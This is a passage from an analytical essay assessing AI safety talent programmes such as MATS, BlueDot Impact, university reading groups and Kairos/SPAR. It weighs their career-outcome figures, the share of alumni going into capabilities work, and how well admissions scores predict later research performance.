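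The four organisations in the table give a rough estimate of the share of MATS alumni who became influential. If each had one or two founders from MATS, those founders make up 4 to 8 of the first 157 alumni, or about 3–5%. MATS's later figure of 10% is broader because it counts co-founders of any active AI safety startup, however small. Adding a few team leads and authors to the founders in the table would still leave the influential share between 3% and 10%.

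MATS's staff seem to expect something similar. When a reader suggested that the top one to five people in the summer 2023 cohort would account for most of its impact, one staff member found this plausible. Five people would be 8% of that cohort of 60. So even after MATS rejects about six in seven applicants, it admits perhaps 20 people for each one or two who shape the field. Selection narrows the search a great deal, but much of the sorting happens later, when people try to do research.

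These rates are far higher than the 1% estimated for ESPR's early students, but most of the difference probably comes from whom the programmes admit. A MATS fellow is typically about ten years older, has already chosen AI safety and often has some research to show. Kidd mentions Hobbhahn among a small group of prodigies for whom "our main job is just to get out of their way", though Hobbhahn himself gives MATS much more credit.

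### What mentors expected and what happened

At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, mentors assessed 56 of the 63 fellows. They thought that within a year 77% (about 43 fellows) could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% (about 23) could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI lab and 16% (about 9) could found a new AI safety research organisation.

The best evidence on how these judgements turned out is a MATS follow-up of the 36 people from that cohort who stayed for the four-month extension. Eighteen of them replied, about five months after it ended. Most of the group had hoped to join an established safety organisation or a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab and succeeded. One person did get a technical job at one, though not in safety. Another had co-founded an organisation, Decode Research. Six of the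 18 were doing independent research, four were taking PhDs, and three had no work.

One known founder out of nine is a poor result, but it isn't a fair test of the mentors. They judged whether fellows could found an organisation, and many people who could prefer not to. The year also had a few months left. Most importantly, the follow-up leaves out the fellows most likely to have succeeded, because 13 of the 63 didn't apply for an extension and anyone with a good job offer in spring 2024 had little reason to.

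The forecast about papers looks more accurate. Of the ten people from this cohort who answered the 2025 survey, seven had a paper at a top conference, close to the 77% that mentors had predicted. But ten volunteers are weak evidence, and the survey didn't require first authorship.

It makes sense that mentors were better at predicting which fellows would write papers than which would found organisations. They had watched fellows do research for ten weeks, but founding an organisation also takes money, a co-founder and a willingness to take risks. A donor who had asked these mentors to name future founders would have received about nine names. There is no public record of whether the founder of Decode Research was among them.

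### Alumni who go into capabilities work

A programme that teaches people how modern AI models work may end up supplying staff to the companies making those models more powerful. In 2023 MATS responded to this and two related criticisms: that programmes like it produce more aspiring researchers than there are jobs, and that they fill the field with people who are naive or too deferential. It called all three concerns real and important.

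Job trends since then partly support the critics. An estimate in the Cognitive Revolution interview is that the AI safety field grows by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS grow by 40–70%. Kidd says employers still struggle to hire because their managers are overstretched, with up to 18 people reporting to one person, and want recruits who can soon lead others. More graduates of introductory courses won't fix that shortage unless some of them become able to lead.

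MATS has published several figures for the share of alumni who move into capabilities work, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. In the 2024 survey, the share was 1.4%, or one respondent. MATS had first reported 7%, but corrected it because some of the people counted had finished too recently or answered too late. Three alumni from the period eventually put themselves in this category, which would give 4.1%, but MATS considers that figure misleading too. Two of the three worked on training models at Anthropic, one of them partly on alignment. The third was in a startup incubator building companies meant to improve AI safety.

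The often-quoted ratio of eight alumni in safety to one in capabilities comes from a comment in an online discussion of MATS. The commenter was evidently on its staff, since they wrote of "our alumni" and cited the programme's long-term career data. If 80% of alumni work in safety, an 8:1 ratio means 10% work in capabilities, about seven times the share in the survey. Alumni who had moved into capabilities may have been less willing to answer the survey, or more alumni may have moved there since.

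An outside estimate is compatible with this. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships and estimated that about 30 of them, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Of the 647 profiles, 218 belonged to MATS alumni. The share of MATS alumni in such jobs would be 4.5% if they were as likely as the others to take them, and 14% if all 30 people came from MATS.

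Defenders of MATS point out that far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities, so each addition to safety matters more. One of them illustrated this with invented numbers. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS added 500 people to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter from MATS guessed that one new safety researcher might make up for as many as 100 in capabilities, although they thought 10 was also reasonable. On either guess, a programme that sends eight people into safety for every one in capabilities is clearly doing good.

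This argument works only if the balance between the two groups is what matters. Someone who worries most about how soon dangerous systems arrive would care about the 500 extra people building them. The argument also requires safety work to be separable from capabilities work, and Kidd denies that it is. He told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work", giving the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly for safety, but it also made chatbots useful enough to attract heavy investment. Kidd is unsure whether that work sped up AI unnecessarily, and thinks someone else would soon have done it.

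Some critics object to the safety jobs too. One argues that safety researchers at frontier labs face pressure to understate how dangerous AI is, so placing talented people there sets the field back. Anyone who accepts this would count many of MATS's apparent successes as failures. More complete career data wouldn't resolve this disagreement, which is about whether the work itself helps.

The ratio also doesn't show whether MATS moved people towards capabilities work or away from it. About a fifth of the winter 2023–24 cohort had expected to spend that winter at a technology company, so some of the alumni now in capabilities might have gone there without the programme. Others may have needed its training and references to get those jobs. Losing people to capabilities work is probably a bigger risk for a fellowship than for a reading group, because a fellowship trains people to the standard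 that AI companies hire at.

### Redwood and the other fellowships

In a conversation that Bergal published in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, described MATS and Redwood as "two different kinds of philosophies" for getting more technical safety research done. He didn't spell out the difference, but it is presumably that Redwood builds up its own research staff while MATS places many newcomers with mentors across the field.

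Shlegeris thinks it is very unclear which approach has done better, and that MATS is "at the very least competitive". He is glad that a huge amount of the research MATS has been involved in exists, and says any rule of thumb that would have told people not to work on MATS in its early days "seems to have gotten wrecked by posterity". His praise carries more weight than an alumnus's would because he runs Redwood, the other organisation in the comparison. But he isn't entirely independent, since he mentors for MATS and Redwood has hired at least one of its fellows, Adam Kaufman.

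His verdict is evidence against a talent search so narrow that it would have backed a few known researchers in 2021 and ignored a student project with five participants. If he is right, the early sceptics were wrong about MATS, but MATS was selective from the start and then grew, so his verdict is weaker evidence for broad training.

Other fellowships seem to keep as large a share of their alumni in the field as MATS does. Clay found that about 80% of alumni across all nine fellowships in the dataset were still working in AI safety, the same share that MATS reports for itself. When several readers were surprised that it was so high, Clay replied that the work had been quick, with no formal definition of an AI safety job, and called the result directional. The data also cover only people who list their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to list it.

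Even if the 80% retention figure is right, it doesn't help a funder choose between fellowships. The nine programmes range from MATS to ones for policy careers and journalism, and if they all retain about 80% of their alumni, funders can learn little from retention about which selects or teaches better. They would need to compare the programmes' counterfactual effects, which Clay was looking for collaborators to study.

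In the same dataset, 15% of MATS alumni had done another fellowship beforehand and 7% did one afterwards. Among alumni of ERA, a fellowship less than half the size of MATS in the data, 10% had done another fellowship before and 20% did one after. ERA therefore seems to be partly a feeder for other fellowships, while MATS is more often the last one people do before a job. MATS shared the most alumni with SPAR, a remote mentorship programme (13 people); AI Safety Camp, whose participants work in teams on research projects (9); and ARENA, a bootcamp in machine learning engineering (7).

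These counts are probably too low, since people are less likely to list smaller or less competitive programmes. Even so, most MATS fellows seem to arrive without having done another fellowship. Some would have benefited from more training first. One alumnus, who attended MATS in 2023 and then learned more machine learning at ARENA, told MATS that if he could have attended in only one year, he would have chosen 2024.

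## Open courses and university reading groups

The open course AGI Safety Fundamentals covered the risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It started in Cambridge in 2021, supplied MATS's first fellows, and later became BlueDot Impact. Harvard's student group ran its own version on campus. Courses and groups like these reach far more people than camps or fellowships, but their organisers usually know much less about what those people did next.

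### How a reading group works

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, designed the curriculum. Reynolds, in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, a participant's notes, lists the topics for early 2023:

1. Artificial general intelligence.
2. Reward misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong behaviour, and instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means, such as gaining resources.
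3. Goal misgeneralisation, in which a system behaves well in training but has learned a goal that leads it astray elsewhere.
4. Task decomposition, which splits work that is too hard for people to check into parts they can check.
5. Adversarial techniques, such as having AI systems look for faults in each other's answers.
6. Interpretability.
7. Governance or, as an alternative, agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems.

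The reading took 80 to 110 minutes a week, about 11 hours in total. That is enough to follow an argument between safety researchers, but far too little to learn to do their research.

BlueDot Impact now assigns two to three hours of reading a week, followed by a two-hour online discussion among about eight people, led by a facilitator who knows the subject. Most of its courses also come in a five-day intensive version. The format is easy to copy. In late 2026, AI Safety Montréal used BlueDot's curriculum for its *AGI Strategy course*, held in person in the city for 10 to 12 people on five Monday evenings.

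The most enthusiastic members then go on to retreats, bootcamps and fellowships, often because someone in the group told them to apply. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives two examples. Adam Kaufman joined Harvard's reading group, where he made most of his close friends, and met Buck Shlegeris at one of its retreats. He then applied to MATS and did the fellowship at Redwood Research, where he now works. Catherine Brewer made friends in Oxford's effective altruism group who were interested in AI safety, and argued with them about it. Someone in the group suggested a summer fellowship, which led to a second fellowship in AI governance and then to a job at Open Philanthropy.

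These later steps may be what gets people to change careers. Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that supports university groups, considers short in-person workshops the best way it knows to get people who have already heard of AI safety into full-time work. ML4Good (2026) runs eight-day residential bootcamps for people at a similar stage, with one track for technical work and another for governance and strategy. Both kinds of event need people who already understand the basics, and reading groups supply them.

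### BlueDot's growth

The team that had run the earlier rounds of AGI Safety Fundamentals founded BlueDot in 2022 to focus on courses. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, its first AI safety course had 400 participants. BlueDot trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, began running courses monthly in 2025, and had trained more than 10,000 people by 2026. It has raised $71 million, including about $5 million that Open Philanthropy granted in 2024.

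Automation made much of this growth possible. In 2022, one employee spent three months full-time on the logistics of a single course. By 2024, the same job took about a fifth of one person's time, and BlueDot had hired facilitators who each led five to ten courses.

Many participants don't finish. In BlueDot's June 2024 alignment course, 67% attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project (Jones, 2024, *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*). BlueDot rated 56% of the projects as high-quality, so about 28% of participants produced a high-quality project, compared with about 15% in the March course.

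This would be a disappointing result for a course that aims to teach everyone it admits, but the course looks much better as a way of selecting people, because a finished project is stronger evidence of research ability than an application form, and BlueDot spent little on the people who dropped out.

### Where the 37% figure comes from

In *2022 AI alignment course impact*, published in May 2024, BlueDot Impact reported that 37% of its 2022 cohort went on to work full-time in AI safety. BlueDot received 450 applications for the course and made 342 offers. The course cost about £440 per student.

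BlueDot used the applicants' CVs, LinkedIn profiles and stated plans to estimate how many already worked in AI safety. About two years later, it searched for each person online and sent a survey. It found 123 people working roughly full-time in the field, or 36% of 342 (BlueDot gives 37%).

| People offered a place in 2022 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Already working in AI safety | 18 | 5% |
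| Wanted to work in AI safety, and later did | 85 | 25% |
| Had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, but later worked in it | 20 | 6% |
| Not found working full-time in AI safety in 2024 | 219 | 64% |

The table assumes that all 18 people who started in the field were still there. BlueDot gives no response rate for the survey, but this matters less than it did for MATS's surveys because BlueDot searched for everyone and kept the people it couldn't find in the denominator. However, BlueDot's staff decided what counted as AI safety work, and they had an interest in a high number.

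A bigger problem is that the 342 were people offered a place on the course. BlueDot admits that in 2022 it had "no idea" who was doing the reading or attending each session. Some of the 123 may have stopped after a week or two, and if so, the course is very unlikely to have launched their careers.

BlueDot claims a much smaller effect for the course. It believes that most of the 20 people with no earlier interest would not have been working in AI safety without it, and that the course helped the other 85 find good roles sooner or do better work in them. The course added at most 20 people (6% of the cohort) if all 85 would have entered the field anyway, and up to 105 (31%) if none of them would have. The true number is probably closer to 20, since the 85 already had at least tentative plans and the field was growing quickly.

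Even the 20 are uncertain, because the group includes people who had done no career planning when they applied and who might have found AI safety a year later through a friend or a book.

Still, 123 people is a large number for one cheap course. About as many alumni of MATS's first four programmes were probably still in the field in 2024, though some people may be in both totals. Working in the field doesn't make someone influential, and BlueDot's study doesn't identify which of the 123 went on to lead teams or found organisations.

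### The figures for 2025 and 2026

BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". Thomas-Walters points out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* that BlueDot publishes no definition of an impactful role, no denominator and no method for this claim.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with BlueDot's other numbers. A quarter of 10,000 people would be 2,500, but BlueDot Impact says elsewhere that "100s" of the people it has trained now work on making AI go well. It estimated in *Startup studio* that only about 2,000 people in total work full-time on AI safety.

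Both claims could be true if "graduates" means only people who finished, if the 25% comes from a few recent courses, or if impactful roles include jobs in biosecurity, which BlueDot also teaches. But a funder who wants to know the share of everyone trained should use the figure of hundreds, not the 25%. If that means 500 people, the share is about 5% of the 10,000, far below the 36% of the 2022 cohort. Some of the drop would be due to timing, because most of the 10,000 took a course in the past two or three years. The rest may be due to growth, because a course that expands from a few hundred people to thousands will probably attract more who are just curious.

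BlueDot has started to search for talent more actively. It says it trains thousands of people a year and places "the highest-potential people" in jobs. Its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, also mentors at MATS, where he suggests projects such as persuading a specific high-value group to commit fully to AI safety. The examples in MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)* include maths olympiad winners, whom SPARC sought as teenagers.

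### Harvard, Cambridge, Stanford and MIT

Harvard's group has the best-documented successes of the four. Besides Kaufman and Gabriel Wu, it helped Max Nadeau, who had decided in high school that human-level AI was coming but didn't know anyone was working on its risks. He calls connecting with Harvard's AI safety community "really counterfactual". Kaufman says much the same about himself, and thinks that without the club he would have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do.

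Neel Nanda of Cambridge is the only person named here from these four groups who passes the tests for influence. He belonged to an effective altruism group because few AI safety groups existed at the time.

The Cambridge and Stanford student communities arguably had more influence through the organisations that came out of them, BlueDot and MATS, which together have since had thousands of participants. Counting the researchers a student community produced can therefore understate its influence, since one that produced no famous researcher could still have changed the field a great deal by producing a few good organisers.

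There is less public evidence for MIT's group. It shared the retreat at which Kaufman met Shlegeris, so it gets part of the credit for one Harvard student's job. MIT's effective altruism group also received little credit in the 2020 survey.

This evidence doesn't show what share of participants go on to work in AI safety. Harvard's introductory fellowship takes about 50 people a semester, so several hundred students may have taken part in the past few years. Three of its members have told their stories publicly because a funder selected them. The number of others who now work in AI safety is unknown and could be five or fifty.

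### The admissions office as a talent search

Harvard, Stanford and MIT each admit around 4% of applicants. Cambridge makes offers to about one in five, but its applicants are a stronger group because nearly all of them expect top grades and they can't apply to Oxford in the same year.

Harvard's AI safety group accepts around half of its applicants, so university admission and the group's own selection together let through about 2%, close to the Atlas Fellowship's rate. A "broad" reading group at Harvard may therefore be working with people as carefully selected as those at an expensive summer camp. The comparison is rough, because universities also admit people for sport, music and family connections, and the students who apply to the group are not a random sample of Harvard students.

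The success of these groups is therefore weaker evidence for breadth itself than for the cheap strategy of teaching openly where someone else has already gathered talented people. How far this strategy can expand depends on how talent is spread across universities.

Suppose that 5% of the 7,000 undergraduates at a selective university could become strong researchers, compared with 1% of the 30,000 at a large public one. The selective university has 350 such students and the public one has 300, so ignoring the public university would mean missing almost half of them. But a group of 100 students drawn at random would include five of them at the selective university and only one at the public one. To include five, the public university's group would need 500 members or a much better way of attracting promising students.

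Ryan Kidd, who came through a Queensland group, is the clearest success from outside the most famous universities, but as a PhD student he had passed a different demanding academic filter. Groups now exist at many more places. The Virginia AI Security Initiative, at a public university in the United States, takes applications for introductory fellowships in both AI safety and AI policy. A funder would need to know how many of its members enter the field compared with Harvard's, and that will take several more years of graduates to establish.

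An online course is a better test of breadth because people can join without getting into a particular university. BlueDot asked its 2022 applicants for CVs or LinkedIn profiles, so it could sort the 123 people in AI safety by where they had studied, but *2022 AI alignment course impact* does not include that breakdown. If most of them had attended a handful of elite universities, the course was largely another way to reach the students whom campus groups reach. If half had studied elsewhere, that would be strong evidence that narrow recruitment misses people.

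The course's applicants were self-selected, however. Of the 105 people who entered the field after applying, 85 had already wanted to work in it. An open course admits anyone interested, but in 2022 very few people had heard of AI safety, and those who had were not typical of the public.

### Kairos and SPAR

Kairos started in 2024 as a home for two programmes, one that supported the organisers of university groups, now called Pathfinder, and the remote mentorship programme SPAR. Soon afterwards, Open Philanthropy closed its fund for university groups and passed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos.

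Pathfinder gives organisers money, mentors and contact with one another. In autumn 2025 it had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, according to Kairos, and it now supports more than 100 organisers a semester, up from 15 at the start. Coefficient Giving has since committed $50 million to Kairos over two years. Part of the plan is to start more groups "at top universities". This makes sense if the aim is to place people quickly, but it will provide less evidence on whether groups work elsewhere.

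SPAR had 309 participants on 80 projects in the same autumn. For its latest round in 2026, it expected to take well over 500, but applications had risen from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, so despite its growth it accepts only roughly one applicant in twelve. That makes it much more selective than BlueDot's 2022 course and not far from MATS, which accepts one in 18.

Kairos reviewed all its past participants and identified about 80 who had moved into full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations. An AI agent searched for what each participant was doing, and staff then checked the results by hand. This method avoids the problem of unanswered surveys, and Kairos was fairly strict about which employers counted. Thomas-Walters describes the review as covering around 80 people, but that is the number who had moved into these jobs.

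The autumn 2025 round alone had 374 participants across the two programmes, which would put the rate at 21% if there had been no other rounds. Across all rounds it must be much lower, though the number should rise because many participants are still students. Kairos thinks that its programmes were the main cause of a large fraction of these moves, partly because many of the people had been through no other AI safety programme. That is better evidence than a satisfied alumnus's opinion, but books, friends or the news could also have influenced them.

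Kairos also reports that its most promising people now start having an impact within about five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it used to expect. If so, delay is a much smaller drawback for university groups than for teenage camps. But the estimate covers only the people Kairos judged to be in roughly the top 10% of SPAR participants and the top 30% of Pathfinder participants. Staff may be more likely to call someone promising after seeing that person drop out of university or leave a well-paid job to work on AI safety, in which case they partly selected people for having moved quickly.

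### Why broad programmes leave thin records

Someone who spends 25 hours on a course may not remember it as a turning point, even if it was one. If the 2023 survey's 329 respondents had been a random sample from a field of 2,000 people, about 20 would have been alumni of BlueDot's 2022 course alone. Only five respondents named the online course among their four main influences. The comparison is loose, because the respondents were not a random sample and some alumni hadn't yet entered the field, but it suggests that a course can have many alumni in AI safety who give it very little credit.

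The course may deserve little credit if most of its alumni would have entered the field anyway. But these counts also favour later programmes. Kaufman, for example, would most naturally appear in MATS's records, because MATS placed him with his future employer and follows up its fellows. He studied a syllabus from the Cambridge course, but its organisers would probably never hear of him.

Student groups have particular trouble keeping track of past members, whereas a camp with 30 students can trace its alumni in an afternoon. Student organisers graduate every few years, often just as the members they recruited are applying for jobs, and a volunteer with exams to take has little reason to trace last year's reading group.

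Causal studies are harder too. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the 2022 course, has written that people take such courses because they are already interested, so "you'll never know the counterfactual". Thomas-Walters suggests a comparison like Leaf's, between narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected applicants. This could work for SPAR, which now turns away thousands of applicants. BlueDot's open 2022 course rejected only 108 people, who may have been much weaker than those it accepted. A reader of the audit proposed randomly assigning applicants to different programmes, which might suit open courses better because everyone would still get a place.

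Kairos is building a shared database, Talent Commons, in which programmes would record participants who consent. Its main purpose is to help employers find candidates, but it could also show who went from a reading group to SPAR and then to MATS. The organisers of a first-stage course could then see what became of their students, provided that student groups join as well as the larger organisations now testing it.

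## How well selectors can predict who will do good research

A talent search works only if its staff can recognise potential before people have done much with it. MATS has come closest to testing this in AI safety, because it can compare applicants' scores with mentors' later ratings of the people it admitted. No AI safety programme has published a study that follows its applicants for decades, so the long-term evidence comes from mathematics, science, chess and sport.

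### The MATS admissions analysis

The analysis dates from May 2026 and covers five cohorts of applicants. It names no author and carries no endorsement from MATS's leadership. It reads like a working paper written with an AI model's help, and its notes refer to CLAUDE.md, the usual name for the file of instructions that users give the coding assistant Claude Code. The tables are more useful than the commentary, which contradicts them in places, but they are preliminary evidence and not an official finding.

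In summer 2026, an AI model did much of the early screening for MATS. It graded each application to the empirical track, which was the largest, and MATS combined the grades into one score, weighting research skills at 50%, technical execution at 35% and soft skills at 15%. Of 2,200 applicants, 600 reached the last stage and about 120 received offers. Those 120 had only just started at the time of the analysis, so the evidence about performance comes from earlier cohorts.

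Applicants to the three previous MATS cohorts (7.0, 8.0 and 9.0) took a standard programming test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* uses a statistic called AUC to measure how well the test predicted admission. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

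| Cohort | Applicants with scores | Admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows with mentor ratings | Correlation with mentor ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

The test predicted admission fairly well, but fellows with higher scores didn't get better ratings from their mentors. Across three small cohorts, the correlation between scores and ratings averaged about −0.09, with a plausible range of roughly −0.23 to +0.05. The analyst recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

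Reviewers could see the coding scores when they made their decisions, so the AUC of 0.70 may mean only that they paid attention to those scores.

### Predictions from the whole application

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the coding score with education, experience and, for the later two cohorts, reviewers' marks. In the three cohorts, these features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in mentors' ratings, which is a measure of how much the ratings differ between fellows. Features that predicted the ratings perfectly would explain 100%. The analyst summarises the result as "less than 25%", although two of the three figures are higher.

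The true figures are probably lower than the reported ones, because a model with many features and few people will fit some of the noise. The model seems to have used five features for cohort 7.0 and nine for the others. The fourth column shows how much of the variance random numbers would have explained, and the last column applies the standard correction.

| Cohort | Fellows | Variance explained | Expected from random numbers | After correction |
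|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 8% | 9% | About 0% |
| 8.0 | 67 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| 9.0 | 55 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

The first model had no predictive power, while the other two had modest predictive power. The difference may be due to the reviewers' marks for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety, which 7.0 didn't have. *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, a separate comparison by MATS, found that these four marks explained 16–18% of the variance in ratings. Counts of skills that an AI model extracted from résumés explained 5–6%, hardly more than chance. MATS used a more sophisticated system than these counts in 2026, but nobody has tested the full version on earlier fellows.

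Publication record was the most consistent signal. According to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, it helped predict mentors' ratings, and models that included it predicted, with AUCs of 0.72–0.78, whether fellows would publish after the programme. Those AUCs are too high, because the analyst tested each model on the same people used to build it. Still, it makes sense that people who have published before will do so again. A camp for 16-year-olds can't use this signal, since almost none of its applicants will have published.

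Anthropic and OpenAI jointly supervise a group of MATS fellows and set applicants a five-hour research engineering task, which ought to be better evidence than a résumé. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of just 0.05 between MATS's combined score and results on this task. With 87 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.26. The two measures were meant to capture similar abilities but hardly agreed, at least among applicants who had already come this far.

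MATS has also tried to test research taste, the ability to judge which research is worth doing, by asking applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that the test predicted whether any mentor wanted an applicant with an AUC of 0.63. Mentors chose 47% of applicants who exceeded expectations on the test and 12% of those who fell below them. The results had almost no correlation with the combined score, so the test seems to add information. But there are no data yet on how those applicants performed, only on whether mentors chose them.

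MATS also flagged 24 people for misusing AI tools on the taste test. On average, they scored about the same as the group who exceeded expectations. As AI models improve, a good answer on an unsupervised test will become weaker evidence of the applicant's own ability.

### Why admitted applicants are a misleading sample

All the performance figures describe people whom MATS admitted. This causes range restriction, in which a correlation weakens because researchers observe only people who scored high on the predictor. Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, give the example of professional basketball, where height has a trivial or even negative correlation with performance. Height helps in basketball, but short people rarely become professionals, so they are missing from the comparison.

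The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that a score correlates with later performance at *r* among all applicants, and that a programme admits strictly by that score. Let *u* be the spread of scores among those admitted, as a fraction of the spread among all applicants. The correlation among those admitted is then:

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

MATS made offers to about 5.5% of applicants in summer 2026. Among the top 5.5% of a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 0.37 times that of the whole curve (*u* ≈ 0.37). A true correlation of 0.5 would therefore shrink to 0.21 if measured only among those selected.

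| Correlation among all 2,200 applicants | Among the top 600 | Among the top 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The selection in this example would work well even though the correlation is only 0.21. The average person admitted would be one standard deviation above the average applicant, which is better than about 84% of applicants. Weak prediction among fellows therefore doesn't show that MATS chose badly.

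The same selection would still miss most of the very best people. If we could rank all 2,200 applicants by how well they would eventually perform, about 8 of the top 22 would be among the 120 admitted, and the other 14 would be among the 2,080 rejected. About one in 15 fellows would be in that top group, compared with about one in 150 rejected applicants.

In *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, MATS reports a similar weakening. The combined score predicts whether a mentor would rank an applicant, with an AUC of 0.82 among everyone on the empirical track but 0.68 among those who reached the last stage. The 0.82 is partly circular, since a low score usually kept an applicant from reaching the mentors. The 0.68 is a fairer measure of whether the score and the mentors agreed.

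However, range restriction is a poor explanation for the coding test's results. MATS didn't admit people strictly by that score, and an AUC of 0.70–0.78 implies that the scores of accepted and rejected applicants overlapped a lot. On a simple bell-curve model, the spread of coding scores would be only about 6–12% narrower among fellows than among all applicants, which is too little to hide a strong correlation.

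Another problem is that an applicant who codes badly needs some other strength to get in. Among fellows, the weaker programmers will therefore tend to be better at other things, which can cancel out the advantage of coding well. If coding scores had a true correlation of 0.2 with performance, and MATS's overall judgement of applicants had a correlation of 0.5, the correlation for coding would fall to about 0.05 among fellows.

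Coding scores correlated negatively (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14) with mentors' ratings of how well fellows' aims matched the programme's mission, which hints that some weaker programmers got in because they cared more about AI safety. The test could therefore be slightly useful for choosing among all applicants, but if it strongly predicted good research, that would probably have shown up even among fellows.

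A programme can avoid these problems by admitting people regardless of their scores and then seeing who does well. Yale University's effective altruism group did this almost by accident. According to *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, the group's organisers spent two years looking for evidence that interview scores predicted how engaged fellows would become, and found none. They couldn't compare fellows with rejected applicants, because rejection might discourage people from engaging. The following autumn they admitted everyone they interviewed, which made a proper test possible. Engagement in a student group is much less demanding than good research, but MATS could run a similar test by choosing a few fellows at random from the applicants near its cut-off.

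### What mentors' ratings measure

Even a perfect prediction of mentors' ratings would only predict how a fellow would impress one or two people over about three months. Mentors give separate marks for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single overall factor accounts for 60–69% of the variation in these marks. It attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for the others. Another possible explanation is that good researchers tend to be good at all four.

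The ratings have other weaknesses as a measure of selection. Mentors help choose their own fellows, so they may be reluctant to conclude they chose badly. A fellow's rating also depends on the project and on how well the fellow and mentor get along, and MATS can't learn much about either from an application. Influence takes years and often comes from things a mentor hardly sees in three months, such as founding an organisation. A fellow who spends the programme on an odd idea that later opens up a research area could easily get a mediocre rating.

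These weaknesses also limit what MATS can learn from changing its selection methods. For cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, each mentor's stream reviewed its own applicants. MATS added a partly centralised review for 9.0. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* found very similar average ratings across the cohorts.

| Cohort | Fellows rated | Average rating out of 10 | Share rated 8 or higher |
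|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7.0 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8.0 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9.0 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

The analyst concludes that the applicant pool probably limits quality more than the selection method does. If so, a wider pipeline could help MATS more than a better test. But mentors may judge each fellow against their idea of a typical fellow. If they do, the average rating would stay near 7 even if fellows became much better. MATS 9.0 also has the best figures in both columns, so the new review may have helped a little.

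The analyst is more confident about ruling people out than about choosing among the strongest applicants. Mentors almost never chose anyone near the bottom of the last-stage applicants, but the analyst calls fine distinctions within the top fifth "largely guesswork". This is a bigger problem for a talent search that hopes to pick one future star from several excellent candidates than for a programme that can take all of them.

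### Olympiad scores and later research

Mathematics allows a test much closer to the ideal, because thousands of teenagers have sat the same kind of exam and then had decades to make discoveries. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) looked up the doctorates, publications, citations and major honours of all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. The sample includes those who later gave up mathematics, so it isn't limited to people who succeeded in the field.

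Competitors can score up to 42 points, and the average was 16. Among people from the same country and the same year's contest, each extra point went with:

- a 1 percentage point higher chance of a mathematics PhD;
- 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations;
- a 0.1 percentage point higher chance of speaking at the International Congress of Mathematicians, a major honour;
- a 0.03 percentage point higher chance of a Fields Medal, one of the most prestigious prizes in mathematics.

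The last two effects are small in absolute terms, but only 1% of competitors spoke at the congress and 0.2% won the Fields Medal. An olympiad gold medallist was 50 times more likely to win a Fields Medal than someone with a PhD from a top-ten mathematics department. That ratio is imprecise because the whole sample included only about nine Fields medallists, but the same pattern holds for publications and citations.

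Each country sends at most its six best young problem-solvers to the Olympiad, so range restriction should be severe here too, but their scores still predicted what they did decades later. One likely reason is that the exam is hard enough to separate excellent students from extraordinary ones. Scores on the hardest problems were better predictors than scores on the easier ones.

Winning could also cause later success by giving a student confidence or a place at a better university. To check this, Agarwal and Gaule compared competitors who narrowly won a medal with those who narrowly missed one, much as Leaf did with its applicants. An earlier draft of the study, Gaulé (2018), concludes that the correlation reflects underlying talent rather than early success leading to more success.

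This study is the best evidence for the talent-search strategy. It supports SPARC and Atlas in treating olympiad results as a sign of ability, but it only shows that skill at difficult mathematics problems predicts success in mathematics research. Agarwal and Gaule note that olympiad problems have known solutions and a short time limit, while research also involves working out which questions to ask. Only 22% of the competitors took a PhD in mathematics. AI safety is further from an olympiad than pure mathematics is, and much of the influence in the field comes from building organisations.

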